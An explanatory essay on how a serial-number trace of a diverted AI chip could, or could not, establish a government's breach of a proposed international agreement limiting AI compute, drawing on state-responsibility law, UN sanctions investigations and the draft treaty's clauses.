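# From a Traced AI Chip to a Government's Responsibility under an International Agreement

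## Background: diverted chips, monitoring bodies and state responsibility

When an AI chip turns up where it should not be, investigators can often use its serial number to work out who held it before. The manufacturer's records connect the number to a first buyer, an invoice connects it to a second, and a shipping document may connect it to a third. This trace ends at the last documented custodian, meaning the last holder whom records rather than inference tie to the chip. The custodian is usually a company, such as a server maker, a reseller, a cloud provider or a shell firm.

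An international agreement on AI would bind governments. A trace can show that a particular firm took delivery of a chip that later disappeared, but this may not show whether any state broke the agreement. The same records are consistent with a government that ordered the diversion (the movement of a lawfully supplied item to an unauthorized user or place), knew about it and let it happen, failed to notice it, or did all it reasonably could to prevent it.

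### Why an agreement would count chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning. Training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data) and running it afterwards both consist largely of multiplications, and an accelerator does many of these at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators. An AI server is a machine that commonly holds eight accelerators in one chassis, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Large buyers mostly order servers, so a diverted shipment may well contain servers rather than loose chips. The server and the accelerators inside it each have a serial number, so an investigator can start from either.

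Governments that wanted to limit AI development would need something they could measure. Accelerators are a better candidate than algorithms because they are physical and expensive, they come from a small number of factories, and the largest models require thousands of them. Anyone can copy an algorithm, and nothing goes missing when they do. The parties to an agreement could set up a monitoring body, a technical organization that receives declarations from governments, sends inspectors to compare them with what is on site, and reports discrepancies. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this kind of work for nuclear material.

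### Agreements on AI as of December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had joined a binding agreement that limits AI chips or AI training and has a body to check compliance. In September 2026, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word except that the White House version has "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

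The US-China agenda on AI has stayed modest, and an inspectorate for chips looks a long way off. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chips were in dispute at that meeting. Washington had tightened its restrictions days earlier, and the summit brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump also used the Asia-Pacific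 leaders' gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The White House accord on AI, which Trump and the leaders of six technology firms signed on September 29, 2026, contains no promises between governments and no undertaking to account for chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced models, but adds that such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct. On December 3, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external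 auditor of model safety by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

The Council of Europe opened a binding Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties report to a conference of their own representatives. It sets no limit on chips and has no inspectors.

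### The draft agreement

To see how a finding against a state would look under an AI agreement, one has to work from a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted such an agreement article by article, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress toward artificial superintelligence, defined more narrowly than in White House usage as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A monitoring body called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, receive registers of chips with serial numbers where available, and approve and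 track transfers. An Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would sit above it, and each member would have a veto over the body's decisions. No state has adopted the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist, describe their numerical limits as best guesses, and leave much of the detail to annexes that have not been drafted.

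The case for the agreement rests on a substantial risk of human extinction, and experts disagree widely about that risk. The chip provisions are useful here whether or not one accepts that case, because any agreement that capped computing power would have to settle who declares the chips, who counts them, and who is responsible when some go missing.

Even a fairly small number of missing servers could matter. The draft agreement measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. Any set of chips above 16 units, an amount that cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Training is limited by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and one above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Scher and colleagues calculate that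 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. An undeclared set of 16 is therefore only a minor problem. But 1,000 H100s, or 125 eight-chip servers, would reach the upper limit in just under twelve days if the larger cluster ran as efficiently. In five weeks they could perform the 3×10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

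A hidden cluster of that size is also hard to find by searching for it directly. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, consider it unclear whether they could locate sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. For smaller quantities, a monitoring body would depend heavily on purchase records, which trace chips only as far as a company.

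### Two routes to a state's responsibility

General rules of international law, much older than AI, determine whether such a company's conduct is attributed to a state. The standard statement of these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to develop and codify international law. Its articles never became a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

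Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold together:

- there is conduct, either an action or an omission, that international law attributes to the state;
- that conduct breaches an international obligation of the state.

A trace alone satisfies neither condition. The International Law Commission's commentary explains that the conduct of private persons is not as such the conduct of the state. This is true regardless of the smuggler's nationality, where the company is registered or where the servers ended up. Something else has to connect the government to what happened, and it can do so in either of two ways.

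The first route to state responsibility is through the state's own acts. If a ministry, an army unit or a customs officer acting in an official role bought or moved the diverted servers, the law treats the purchase or transport as the state's, which lawyers call attribution. The same can hold for a private broker who worked on a government's instructions.

The other route to state responsibility is a failure to prevent the diversion. The smuggling is still the smuggler's act, but the government is responsible for its own omission. The Commission's example is the seizure of an embassy by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Similarly, suppose a supplier warns a customs service about a particular consignment of chips, and the service releases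 it without opening a crate. The state may then have breached a duty of due diligence, the duty to take the measures reasonably available to it, even if no official profited from the shipment. Toleration, in which the government knew of the diversion and could have stopped it but did not, is the graver form of the same failure.

A government can breach a duty of due diligence only if it had an obligation to prevent the conduct in question. International law contains no general duty to prevent everything private persons might do to another country's disadvantage, so the analyst has to identify the commitment or customary rule that required prevention in the case at hand. Failing to prevent diversion is also a very different accusation from taking part in it. A government that secretly ordered diverted servers cheated its treaty partners, while one that failed to prevent the diversion may only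 have employed too few inspectors, and the remedy might be training and money instead of sanctions. An analyst who confuses the two will either accuse an incompetent government of cheating or excuse one that cheated.

### What a sanctions panel does

Investigators who monitor UN sanctions have dealt with this gap between a traced object and a government for decades. When the Security Council imposes sanctions such as an arms embargo, it normally creates a committee of all 15 Council members to administer them. Many of these committees have the help of a sanctions panel, a small group of independent experts whom the UN hires as temporary consultants. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) counted nine such groups in June 2024, serving ten of the 14 committees that then existed.

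The UN Security Council's use of expert panels to monitor sanctions developed from its sanctions on UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement. In 1999 Robert Fowler, who chaired the committee for those sanctions, found that states were not enforcing them and proposed that experts trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council agreed, and in March 2000 the resulting panel published a report in which it accused private companies and sitting heads of state by name. Panels on Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia followed.

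A panel's members make field visits, question governments and alleged violators, search databases, report their findings, and recommend people or companies for the sanctions list. The committee and the Security Council decide what happens next. Kapoor writes that the panels' recurrent problems include uneven cooperation and interference from states, and recommendations that nobody carries out. She also notes that their working methods, including their standards of evidence, are ad hoc and not codified.

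On the most serious questions, the Coalition Technical Body would be in a position comparable to that of a UN sanctions panel. It could refuse a transfer of chips or order a pause in a training run, which no panel can do, but either of the two governments on the Executive Council could veto its decisions, and one of them might be the government under suspicion. The two settings differ in the obligation, because the UN Security Council's sanctions decisions already bind every UN member, so a panel that finds a lapse can name the duty that the state neglected.

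### What present smuggling cases can show

No such duty exists yet for chips. The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 involve actual or alleged breaches of national export controls, mainly those of the United States, which has restricted sales of Nvidia's high-end chips to China since August 2022. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* gives an overview of these cases. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with those of an invented company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people affiliated with a California-based company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. The United States is also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, over allegations that it routed large quantities of advanced chips to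 Chinese firms.

The Texas labels show that what is printed on a box can be unreliable. According to the same report, US chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, so investigators need to check the license before concluding that an H200 in a Chinese data center was diverted. Chinese technology companies also lease roughly 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, where they can use chips that stay at the location recorded in the paperwork. In mid-November 2026 the US government responded with a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve customers in China and certain other countries to identify their end users.

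The cases are much less useful on state responsibility. An export control is the domestic law of the exporting country. It places no international obligation on the government of the place where the chips arrive, and no treaty requires that government to stop the imports. Even if one of its ministries had ordered the smuggled servers, making the conduct clearly attributable to the state, the second condition of Article 2, breach of an international obligation, would not be met. The cases can therefore serve as analogies for the evidence an analyst would meet, but none of them involves a breach of an AI agreement.

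When reporters asked about Megaspeed, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We do not enforce America's export controls". He added that Singapore did not want companies to abuse it as a conduit. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed under its own rules, for alleged false declarations about servers. A party to the draft agreement could not give Wong's answer, because it would have promised the other parties to keep track of the large chip clusters in its own jurisdiction.

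## What a completed trace proves about a state

Suppose an agreement on AI chips is in force and inspectors find an undeclared server in a rented building. The manufacturer recognizes the serial number. A server maker and a distributor hand over their invoices, and a warehouse firm in another country produces a receipt for the machine, dated 14 months before the inspectors found it. Nobody has a later record, so the tracing ends there. An analyst at the monitoring body has to decide what she can write about a government.

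### What the records contain

She knows the item's identity, including its model and roughly when the factory built it. She also knows that the warehouse firm was the last documented custodian, and she knows the date of the last record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents an auditor would assemble to get this far: contracts, bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo), transport logs and the receiving facility's intake records. Such documents exist because somebody handed the goods over openly and wanted proof of it, which a diverter has no reason to provide.

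The records therefore do not show who authorized the next step, who paid for it or who knew about it, which are the facts that matter most for a state's responsibility. They show only that the diversion happened at some point in those 14 months, during which the server may have had one further holder or several.

The analyst's facts are only as reliable as the paperwork behind them. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own and useful mainly against diverters of low to moderate sophistication, because people forge documents and companies obscure who owns them. Once a foreign company owns the chips, investigators may need a cooperation agreement between governments to see its books. Smugglers can also move a label to different hardware. If the documents are genuine and the label is on the right machine, what the analyst can write depends on who the last documented custodian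 was.

### A private distributor

Most traces of AI chips would probably stop at a private company. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, lists twelve alleged cases of diversion drawn from indictments and press investigations. In every case, the alleged diverter is a company or an individual trader. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under US investigation, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

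The analyst can use a trace like this to report when the company took delivery and that it has not shown where the goods went. She also learns which country's authorities could have inspected the company, so she knows which government to question, but she can't yet write anything about that government's conduct.

A company is not guilty of diversion merely because it was part of the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US rules do not hold Nvidia or a server maker responsible for what a distributor's customer does with the chips unless the supplier had "knowledge" of the planned diversion, although the supplier must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs. It would be odd to hold the government of the country where the distributor rents an office to a stricter standard than the company that sold the chips.

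Fifty thousand processors would fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers, and customs officers are more likely to have noticed that many machines leaving than one. But serial numbers don't show what officials knew, so the analyst would need customs declarations, warnings or correspondence to support this inference.

### A state-funded buyer

Things look worse for a government when the customers are its own institutions. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. C4ADS counted only chips the documents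 named explicitly, and considers its totals an underestimate.

The records here show that public institutions paid for the chips, presumably with public money. They do not show who authorized the purchase. A ministry may have told a university to obtain the chips by any available route, or a professor may have put a model number in a tender and taken the cheapest offer. State ownership and funding alone do not make an institution's purchase an act of the state, so the analyst still needs evidence about the institution's legal powers or the instructions it received.

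The case that a government knew about the purchases is stronger when the buyer is state-funded. C4ADS found the purchases in the government's own files, so the government possessed the information, even if no official responsible for chips had read the notices. A government can also audit its own universities, so it would have trouble claiming that it had no means of finding out, though it might claim this about a shell company.

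None of this is currently a breach, and Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. If an agreement required approval for chip transfers, the same 56 chips would raise the question of why no one had applied.

### A government that promised not to re-export

Arms exporters often require an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states that it will be the final user and promises not to pass the goods on without the exporter's permission. When a government signs one, the trace ends at a state that has made a specific promise about the item. Even in this case, which should be the easiest to prove, much can remain unresolved, as it did with the mortar rounds found in Sudan in 2024.

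Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since 2023. A UN arms embargo covers the western region of Darfur. On November 19, 2024, fighters allied with the army ambushed an RSF convoy carrying ammunition from southern Libya into Darfur. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025), the UN sanctions panel for Darfur wrote that the haul reportedly included eight crates of 81mm mortar rounds, and that most of the crates had defaced markings.

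Some markings survived, and the militia posted photos and videos of them. The rounds carried six-digit codes beginning with 46, which an expert interviewed by the broadcaster France 24 recognized as the mark of the Bulgarian manufacturer Dunarit, according to Novinite's *How Bulgarian Mortars Ended Up in Sudan's Darfur Desert*. Dunarit's chief executive did not deny that the company had made the rounds, but he said it had followed every export rule and questioned whether the videos were authentic.

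Reuters reporters then saw the letters behind the investigation, and TimesLIVE published their account as *UN panel investigates UAE links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025). In a letter dated December 19, 2024, Bulgaria told the panel that it had shipped 81mm rounds with the same serial number to the military of the United Arab Emirates in 2019. Multiple rounds shared what Reuters calls a serial number, so it must identify a batch. Each AI chip has its own number, so the identification would be firmer.

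Bulgaria's foreign ministry told Reuters that nobody had asked its permission to re-export the ammunition and that it had not licensed any such exports to Sudan. Its answer suggests that the sale came with a condition on re-export, although Reuters does not mention a signed certificate. The foreign minister, Georg Georgiev, later defended his country's controls as among the strictest anywhere and said he would rely only on documented information, according to BNT's *Bulgaria strictly adheres to arms export rules, foreign minister says*.

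The Emirates deny arming the RSF. When Reuters asked about the Bulgarian rounds, Emirati officials pointed to the panel's annual report, which they said "makes clear there is not substantiated evidence" of Emirati arms or related support for the group. Citing the short deadline, they had also declined to give the panel the cargo manifests it requested for 15 flights from the Emirates to Chad. They instead described food, medicine and civilian vehicles on three flights.

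The officials' reading of the report goes too far. In its chapter on weapons, the United Nations panel named no country as the source of the rounds, and wrote that it had asked possible manufacturers and the authorities of two unnamed states for information. The panel delivered its report on December 23, four days after the date on Bulgaria's letter, so the answer may have come too late. Its rules of evidence may also have kept it from naming a source. It accepted photographs only if several independent experts corroborated them or, failing that, at least three independent witnesses had been present when they were taken. The panel did not clear anyone by reaching no conclusion about origin, and the letters that Reuters saw show that it was still pursuing the question. Sudan's government sent the Security Council a letter disputing the Emirates' account of the report, according to Security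 Council Report's *S/2025/277* (2025).

More has become public since then, but no finding on the mortar rounds. In September 2026 a separate UN fact-finding mission described a network of companies based in the Emirates, Colombia, Chad and other countries that had helped fuel the war, according to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). The Emirates repeated that they had provided no arms, according to The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026). In October Britain was calling for publication of the sanctions panel's newest report, according to allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026).

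On its own, the trace makes a much stronger case than one that ends at a distributor. If Emirati commanders sent the rounds to the RSF, the analyst needs no further link to the state. But five years passed between the export and the ambush, and the convoy set out from Libya, so the trace doesn't show how the rounds reached the RSF. The government may have decided to supply the RSF, or it may have given the rounds to an ally in Libya who passed them on. An officer may have sold them, or thieves may have emptied a depot. A company may also have handled them. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan*, France 24 examined European arms makers' deals with International Golden Group, an Emirati supplier that now belongs to the state-backed Edge Group. If the rounds went astray while a company held them, the analyst must again ask whether a state-owned firm acted for the state.

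A signed promise not to re-export the goods without permission would remove part of this uncertainty. Any deliberate re-export without permission would break it, even a transfer to a Libyan ally, so the analyst would not have to show that the government meant to arm the RSF. Theft would not break the promise, because the government would not have re-exported anything, though it may have guarded its depots badly. A promise to Bulgaria is also a separate obligation from the UN embargo, so a finding that the Emirates broke one would not establish that they broke the other.

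Amnesty International's *Advanced Chinese weaponry provided by UAE identified in breach of arms embargo* (2025) reached a firmer conclusion about another weapon by elimination. It identified a Chinese AH-4 howitzer that Sudan's army had captured from the RSF. The Emirates are the only country known to have imported that model, in 2019, and Amnesty took this as a sign of continuing Emirati support. It is reasonable to infer that the howitzer was once Emirati if the public data on arms transfers are complete. Inferring that the Emirati government supported the RSF again depends on ruling out a sale, a theft or an intermediary.

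The chip trade also uses end-user statements, and Avellar and Grunewald include them among the documents that an auditor would check against a US export license. But the customer makes the statement and is usually a company, so a broken promise is evidence against that company. For a trace to end as the Bulgarian one did, a government would have to buy chips in its own name, for example for a national data center, and make the promise itself.

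### The date of the transfer

The Sudan case was easy in one respect, because the arms embargo already applied whenever the rounds crossed into Darfur. The panel cites a 2004 Security Council resolution as the source of the embargo, and Novinite reports that the rounds date from 2019.

The date of a transfer can decide the case. Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility provides that a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. An analyst must therefore show that the transfer took place, and that it did so after the obligation began.

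The UN Secretary-General ran into this problem with Iran. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and restricted transfers of arms and missile technology from Iran, starting on January 16, 2016. In the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2018), Secretary-General António Guterres reported on debris from five missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched at Saudi Arabia since July 2017. His staff examined it at first hand and compared tanks, valves, steering vanes and markings. They concluded that the missiles shared key design features with a type that Iran manufactures and that Iran had made some of the parts. They could not say when the missiles or parts had left Iran, and in particular whether they had left after January 16, 2016. (The UN's panel on Yemen, working under a different embargo, did reach a finding against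 Iran over such missiles.)

The same thing happened with other weapons. Guterres's staff were confident that Iran had made some of the arms that Bahrain had seized after the start date, and some of the materiel in an explosive-laden drone boat that Emirati forces had recovered, but they found no indication of when the items had left Iran. A Hamas leader's televised statement that Iran had supplied military equipment, including after the 2014 Gaza conflict, did not help much either, because that period began before the restrictions took effect and continued afterward.

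An earlier transfer would not have been lawful. The United Nations report notes that it would have fallen under Security Council resolutions of 2006 and 2007, which lapsed on the day the new restrictions began. The doubt was therefore mostly about which obligation Iran might have breached. A first agreement on AI chips would have no such predecessor, so moving a chip across a border the day before the agreement entered into force would have breached no international obligation.

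The same 2018 report describes four shipments of dual-use goods (items with both civilian and military uses) that the Emirates seized on their way to Iran, one in May 2016 and three during 2017. The goods included 40 cylindrical segments of tungsten and a titanium rod. Because the authorities caught the goods in transit, the seizures showed when the transfers took place, and the dispute could focus on who should have asked the Security Council for approval. Iran said the exporting state should have. A monitoring body that finds chips already running in a data center has no seizure date to show when they were transferred.

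### Chips that arrived before the agreement

The existing stock of AI chips makes this a serious difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Because newer chips count for more than one H100 each, the number of chips is lower, between 211,000 and about 1.1 million, with a median of 466,000. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

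Epoch AI's researchers estimated chip smuggling in two ways and blended the results. On the supply side, they added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for undetected cases, guessing that detected smuggling makes up 10 to 80 percent of the total, and got a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors that reporters had found by the volume each might sell, and got about 700,000.

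The exact figures are uncertain because two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, supply about nine tenths of the alleged total, and no court had ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Two other public estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall in a similar range. They offer limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk's estimate extends the Center's, and Epoch AI also modeled its vendor calculation on the Center's. Even the low end is enough for the dating problem, since it would fill about 18,000 sets of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest set that the draft agreement would leave undeclared.

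If the last record of the server in the rented building dates from 2025 and the agreement from 2028, smugglers may have brought the server into the country in 2025, when no agreement forbade it, or in 2029, when one did. The serial number would be the same either way. A government accused of allowing the transfer could answer that the server belongs to the old stock, and with several hundred thousand such chips in circulation, that would be plausible.

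That defense weakens slowly over time. A chip made after entry into force cannot have arrived before it, so the analyst should check the date of manufacture first. As old chips wear out or become obsolete, a growing share of the chips inspectors find will be too new for the defense to apply. In the first years, however, most chips in the world will predate the agreement.

### What a baseline inventory would change

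The parties could shorten the argument by listing the serial number of every chip they hold on the day the agreement takes effect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect declarations at entry to bring most existing chips under control, and searches to deal with any that remain hidden. They argue that if the parties also track new chips from the factory, nobody should need to look for hidden stock after these initial searches.

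With such a list, the analyst can sort a discovered chip by its history:

- If the chip is on a party's list but turns up somewhere else, it moved after the agreement began. The last inspection that counted it narrows the date further.
- If the chip is on no list and the factory built it after entry into force, its whole journey took place under the agreement.
- If the chip is on no list and is older than the agreement, either someone left it out of the declarations or it came later from a country outside the agreement.

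If a cluster is large enough to require declaration, each explanation points to a failure under the agreement, so the government could no longer end the discussion by saying that the chips were old. The analyst may never learn which failure occurred. A government can also submit an incomplete declaration honestly, because a firm that bought smuggled servers has good reason to hide them from its own government. A chip that was in a small exempt set on the first day needed no declaration, and its owner may have linked it to others only later.

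Existing records could not replace the inventory. Avellar and Grunewald note that US authorities' records total what exporters have shipped but do not list what a site contains now. The United States requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers with a special authorization. Ownership is also unclear for part of the world's stock. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be matched to an owning company, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

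The parties would also have to choose the inventory date carefully. If they took the inventory a year after announcing an agreement, anyone who wanted undeclared chips would have that year to bring them in, and an analyst who later found one could not tell whether it had arrived during that year or been smuggled in 2025.

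## Which obligation the diverted chip breaches, and whose

Once the analyst can date a chip's movement, she has to identify the rule it broke. The wording of that rule determines how much she must prove about the government, so the same server in a rented building can establish a breach under one clause and almost nothing under another.

Three kinds of obligation could apply to a diverted chip:

- **A ban on the state's own transfers.** The government promises not to sell or ship chips itself, so the analyst must prove that it did.
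- **A duty to make adequate efforts.** The government promises to take reasonable steps against diversion by other people, so she must prove that its steps fell short. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct.
- **A duty to account for an inventory.** The government promises a correct list of the chips in its jurisdiction, so a wrong entry can be the breach, whoever moved the chip. This is usually an obligation of result, a duty to bring about an outcome.

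### Five clauses in the draft agreement

The draft agreement contains all three kinds of obligation. The table shows how far a diverted chip would go toward establishing a breach of each relevant clause in Articles V and VI.

| Clause | What each party promises | What the diverted chip alone establishes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(1) | It "ensures" that every covered chip cluster in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility | An undeclared cluster exists, if inspectors found enough chips together | Possibly the government's own failure, depending on what "ensures" means |
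| V(2) | It makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters | The monitoring missed something | What the government did, and why that was not enough |
| V(5) | It files a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days | The register is wrong or out of date, if it places the chip elsewhere | The date of the move, compared with the date of the last filing |
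| V(6) | It gives 14 days' notice of planned transfers, which need approval | A transfer took place without notice or approval | Who planned it, and whether the government had to know |
| VI(4) | It does not sell or transfer chips without authorization | Somebody made an unauthorized transfer | A link between that person and the state |

The analyst first has to work out how much computing power was found, because a covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents. One server with eight H100s is below that limit, so nobody had to declare it. Scher and colleagues give three such servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. Two servers would have exactly 16, and the draft doesn't settle whether they are covered, because V(1) applies above 16 and V(2) describes the exempt sets as having less than 16. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is over the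 limit.

The main promise that applies to the lone H100 server is the one in V(2) to make reasonable efforts, by which Scher and colleagues have in mind monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. They considered requiring parties to register every such chip and every sale, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once the parties have cataloged the clusters. A government can make reasonable efforts and still miss one server, so finding the server proves little about the government's compliance unless the analyst also learns how it monitored sales.

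V(6) looks stricter, because it covers "any planned transfer of AI chips" with no minimum size. Read literally, it would require two weeks' notice before a dealer sold a single chip to a local laboratory. That is hard to reconcile with the drafters' decision not to register small sales, so the parties would probably apply it only to chips from declared facilities. The word "planned" also makes a breach harder to prove, because a government can give notice only of transfers it knows about, and smugglers conceal theirs. The analyst would have to show that officials knew of the plan, or that the government had never required chip owners to report their plans.

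Under VI(4), "No Party sells or transfers" chips without authorization. The parties are states, but companies do nearly all the selling. On a narrow reading, the clause bans only the state's own transfers, so a private smuggler's sale doesn't breach it. Scher and colleagues' comparisons fit this reading. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on transfers, which is addressed to governments, and note that the United States passed a separate law in 1998 to make its own companies comply. They also mention private entities where they want to include them, as in Article IV, where a party agrees not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct a training run above the limits.

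The clause could also be read more broadly, to cover chips sold by private sellers, because it creates a presumption of approval for sales "within or between Parties". That presumption would regulate very little if it covered only chips that governments sell. But if an analyst relies on the broader reading to accuse a government, the government can answer that it sold nothing. The narrow reading is safer for an accusation, although the analyst would still have to prove all of the state's involvement.

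The trace is most useful for checking the register in V(5). Suppose a government files a register on March 1 that places a server in a declared data center, and inspectors find the server in a rented building on April 10. If a warehouse receipt shows that the server left the data center in February, the register was wrong when the government filed it. The analyst can establish this from these two documents without knowing who took the server. If the receipt shows that it left on March 5, the register was correct when filed and the next one is not due until May 30, so she has to rely on the transfer clauses.

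She may not need to find the missing chip. If inspectors count 7,992 chips in a facility registered as holding 8,000, either the register is wrong or eight chips have moved. The government could not explain the difference by saying that the chips had failed and gone to a scrap dealer, because under V(7) a broken chip counts as a working one until the monitoring body has certified its destruction.

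The register has gaps because a government has to list only the chips in covered clusters, and their serial numbers only "where available". A chip that had always been in small exempt sets would never appear in the register.

### How strict "ensures" is

If inspectors find four eight-chip H100 servers running undeclared in one building, that is clearly a covered cluster, so V(1) applies. On a literal reading, the government is in breach because it promised that all such clusters would be in declared facilities, and this one isn't. This would be strict liability, meaning responsibility without fault, since the government would be in breach even if it had searched diligently and a criminal had deceived it.

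International judges have read the word "ensure" more leniently in another treaty. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this phrase in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It held that the phrase creates an obligation of conduct, meaning that the state must use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain the company's compliance but does not guarantee it.

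The Chamber gave several reasons:

- A treaty binds states, while a mining company is subject to domestic law. The responsibility to ensure connects the two by obliging the state to use its power over the company, so the state's duty concerns how it uses that power.
- Treaty drafters often choose "ensure" as a middle course. They consider it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction. They also consider it unsatisfactory to rely on the rule that private conduct is not the state's.
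- The French and Spanish texts of the Convention use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest watching over something rather than guaranteeing it.
- The Convention itself exempts a sponsoring state from liability for damage if it has adopted laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

The Chamber therefore rejected strict liability. A sponsoring state is liable only for its own failure, and its accuser must prove that this failure caused the damage. If a monitoring body read V(1) in the same way, it would respond to the four servers by investigating what the government had done to prevent an undeclared cluster.

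This standard is not lenient, because the Chamber said that diligence requires more demanding measures as the risk grows. A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) called the Chamber's breakdown of the obligation possibly the strongest part of the opinion from the standpoint of environmental law.

A government accused under V(1) would certainly quote the opinion, but its accusers would have good replies. An advisory opinion about seabed mining does not bind the parties to a chip agreement. The draft agreement has no exemption for a state that passed reasonable laws. The drafters also wrote "ensures" in one paragraph and "reasonable efforts" in the next, which suggests that the first was meant to demand more. The stricter reading also fits their purpose, because they argue that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, and a government's good intentions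 would not help if somebody did.

However, Scher and colleagues themselves expect that clusters below 100 H100s may be hard to locate. A strict duty would put conscientious governments in breach every time a smuggler hid 20 chips, and a finding of breach would soon mean very little. The obligation of conduct is the more plausible reading of V(1) for a cluster that a private person has hidden. It would be better if the parties settled the question in the treaty, which one sentence could do.

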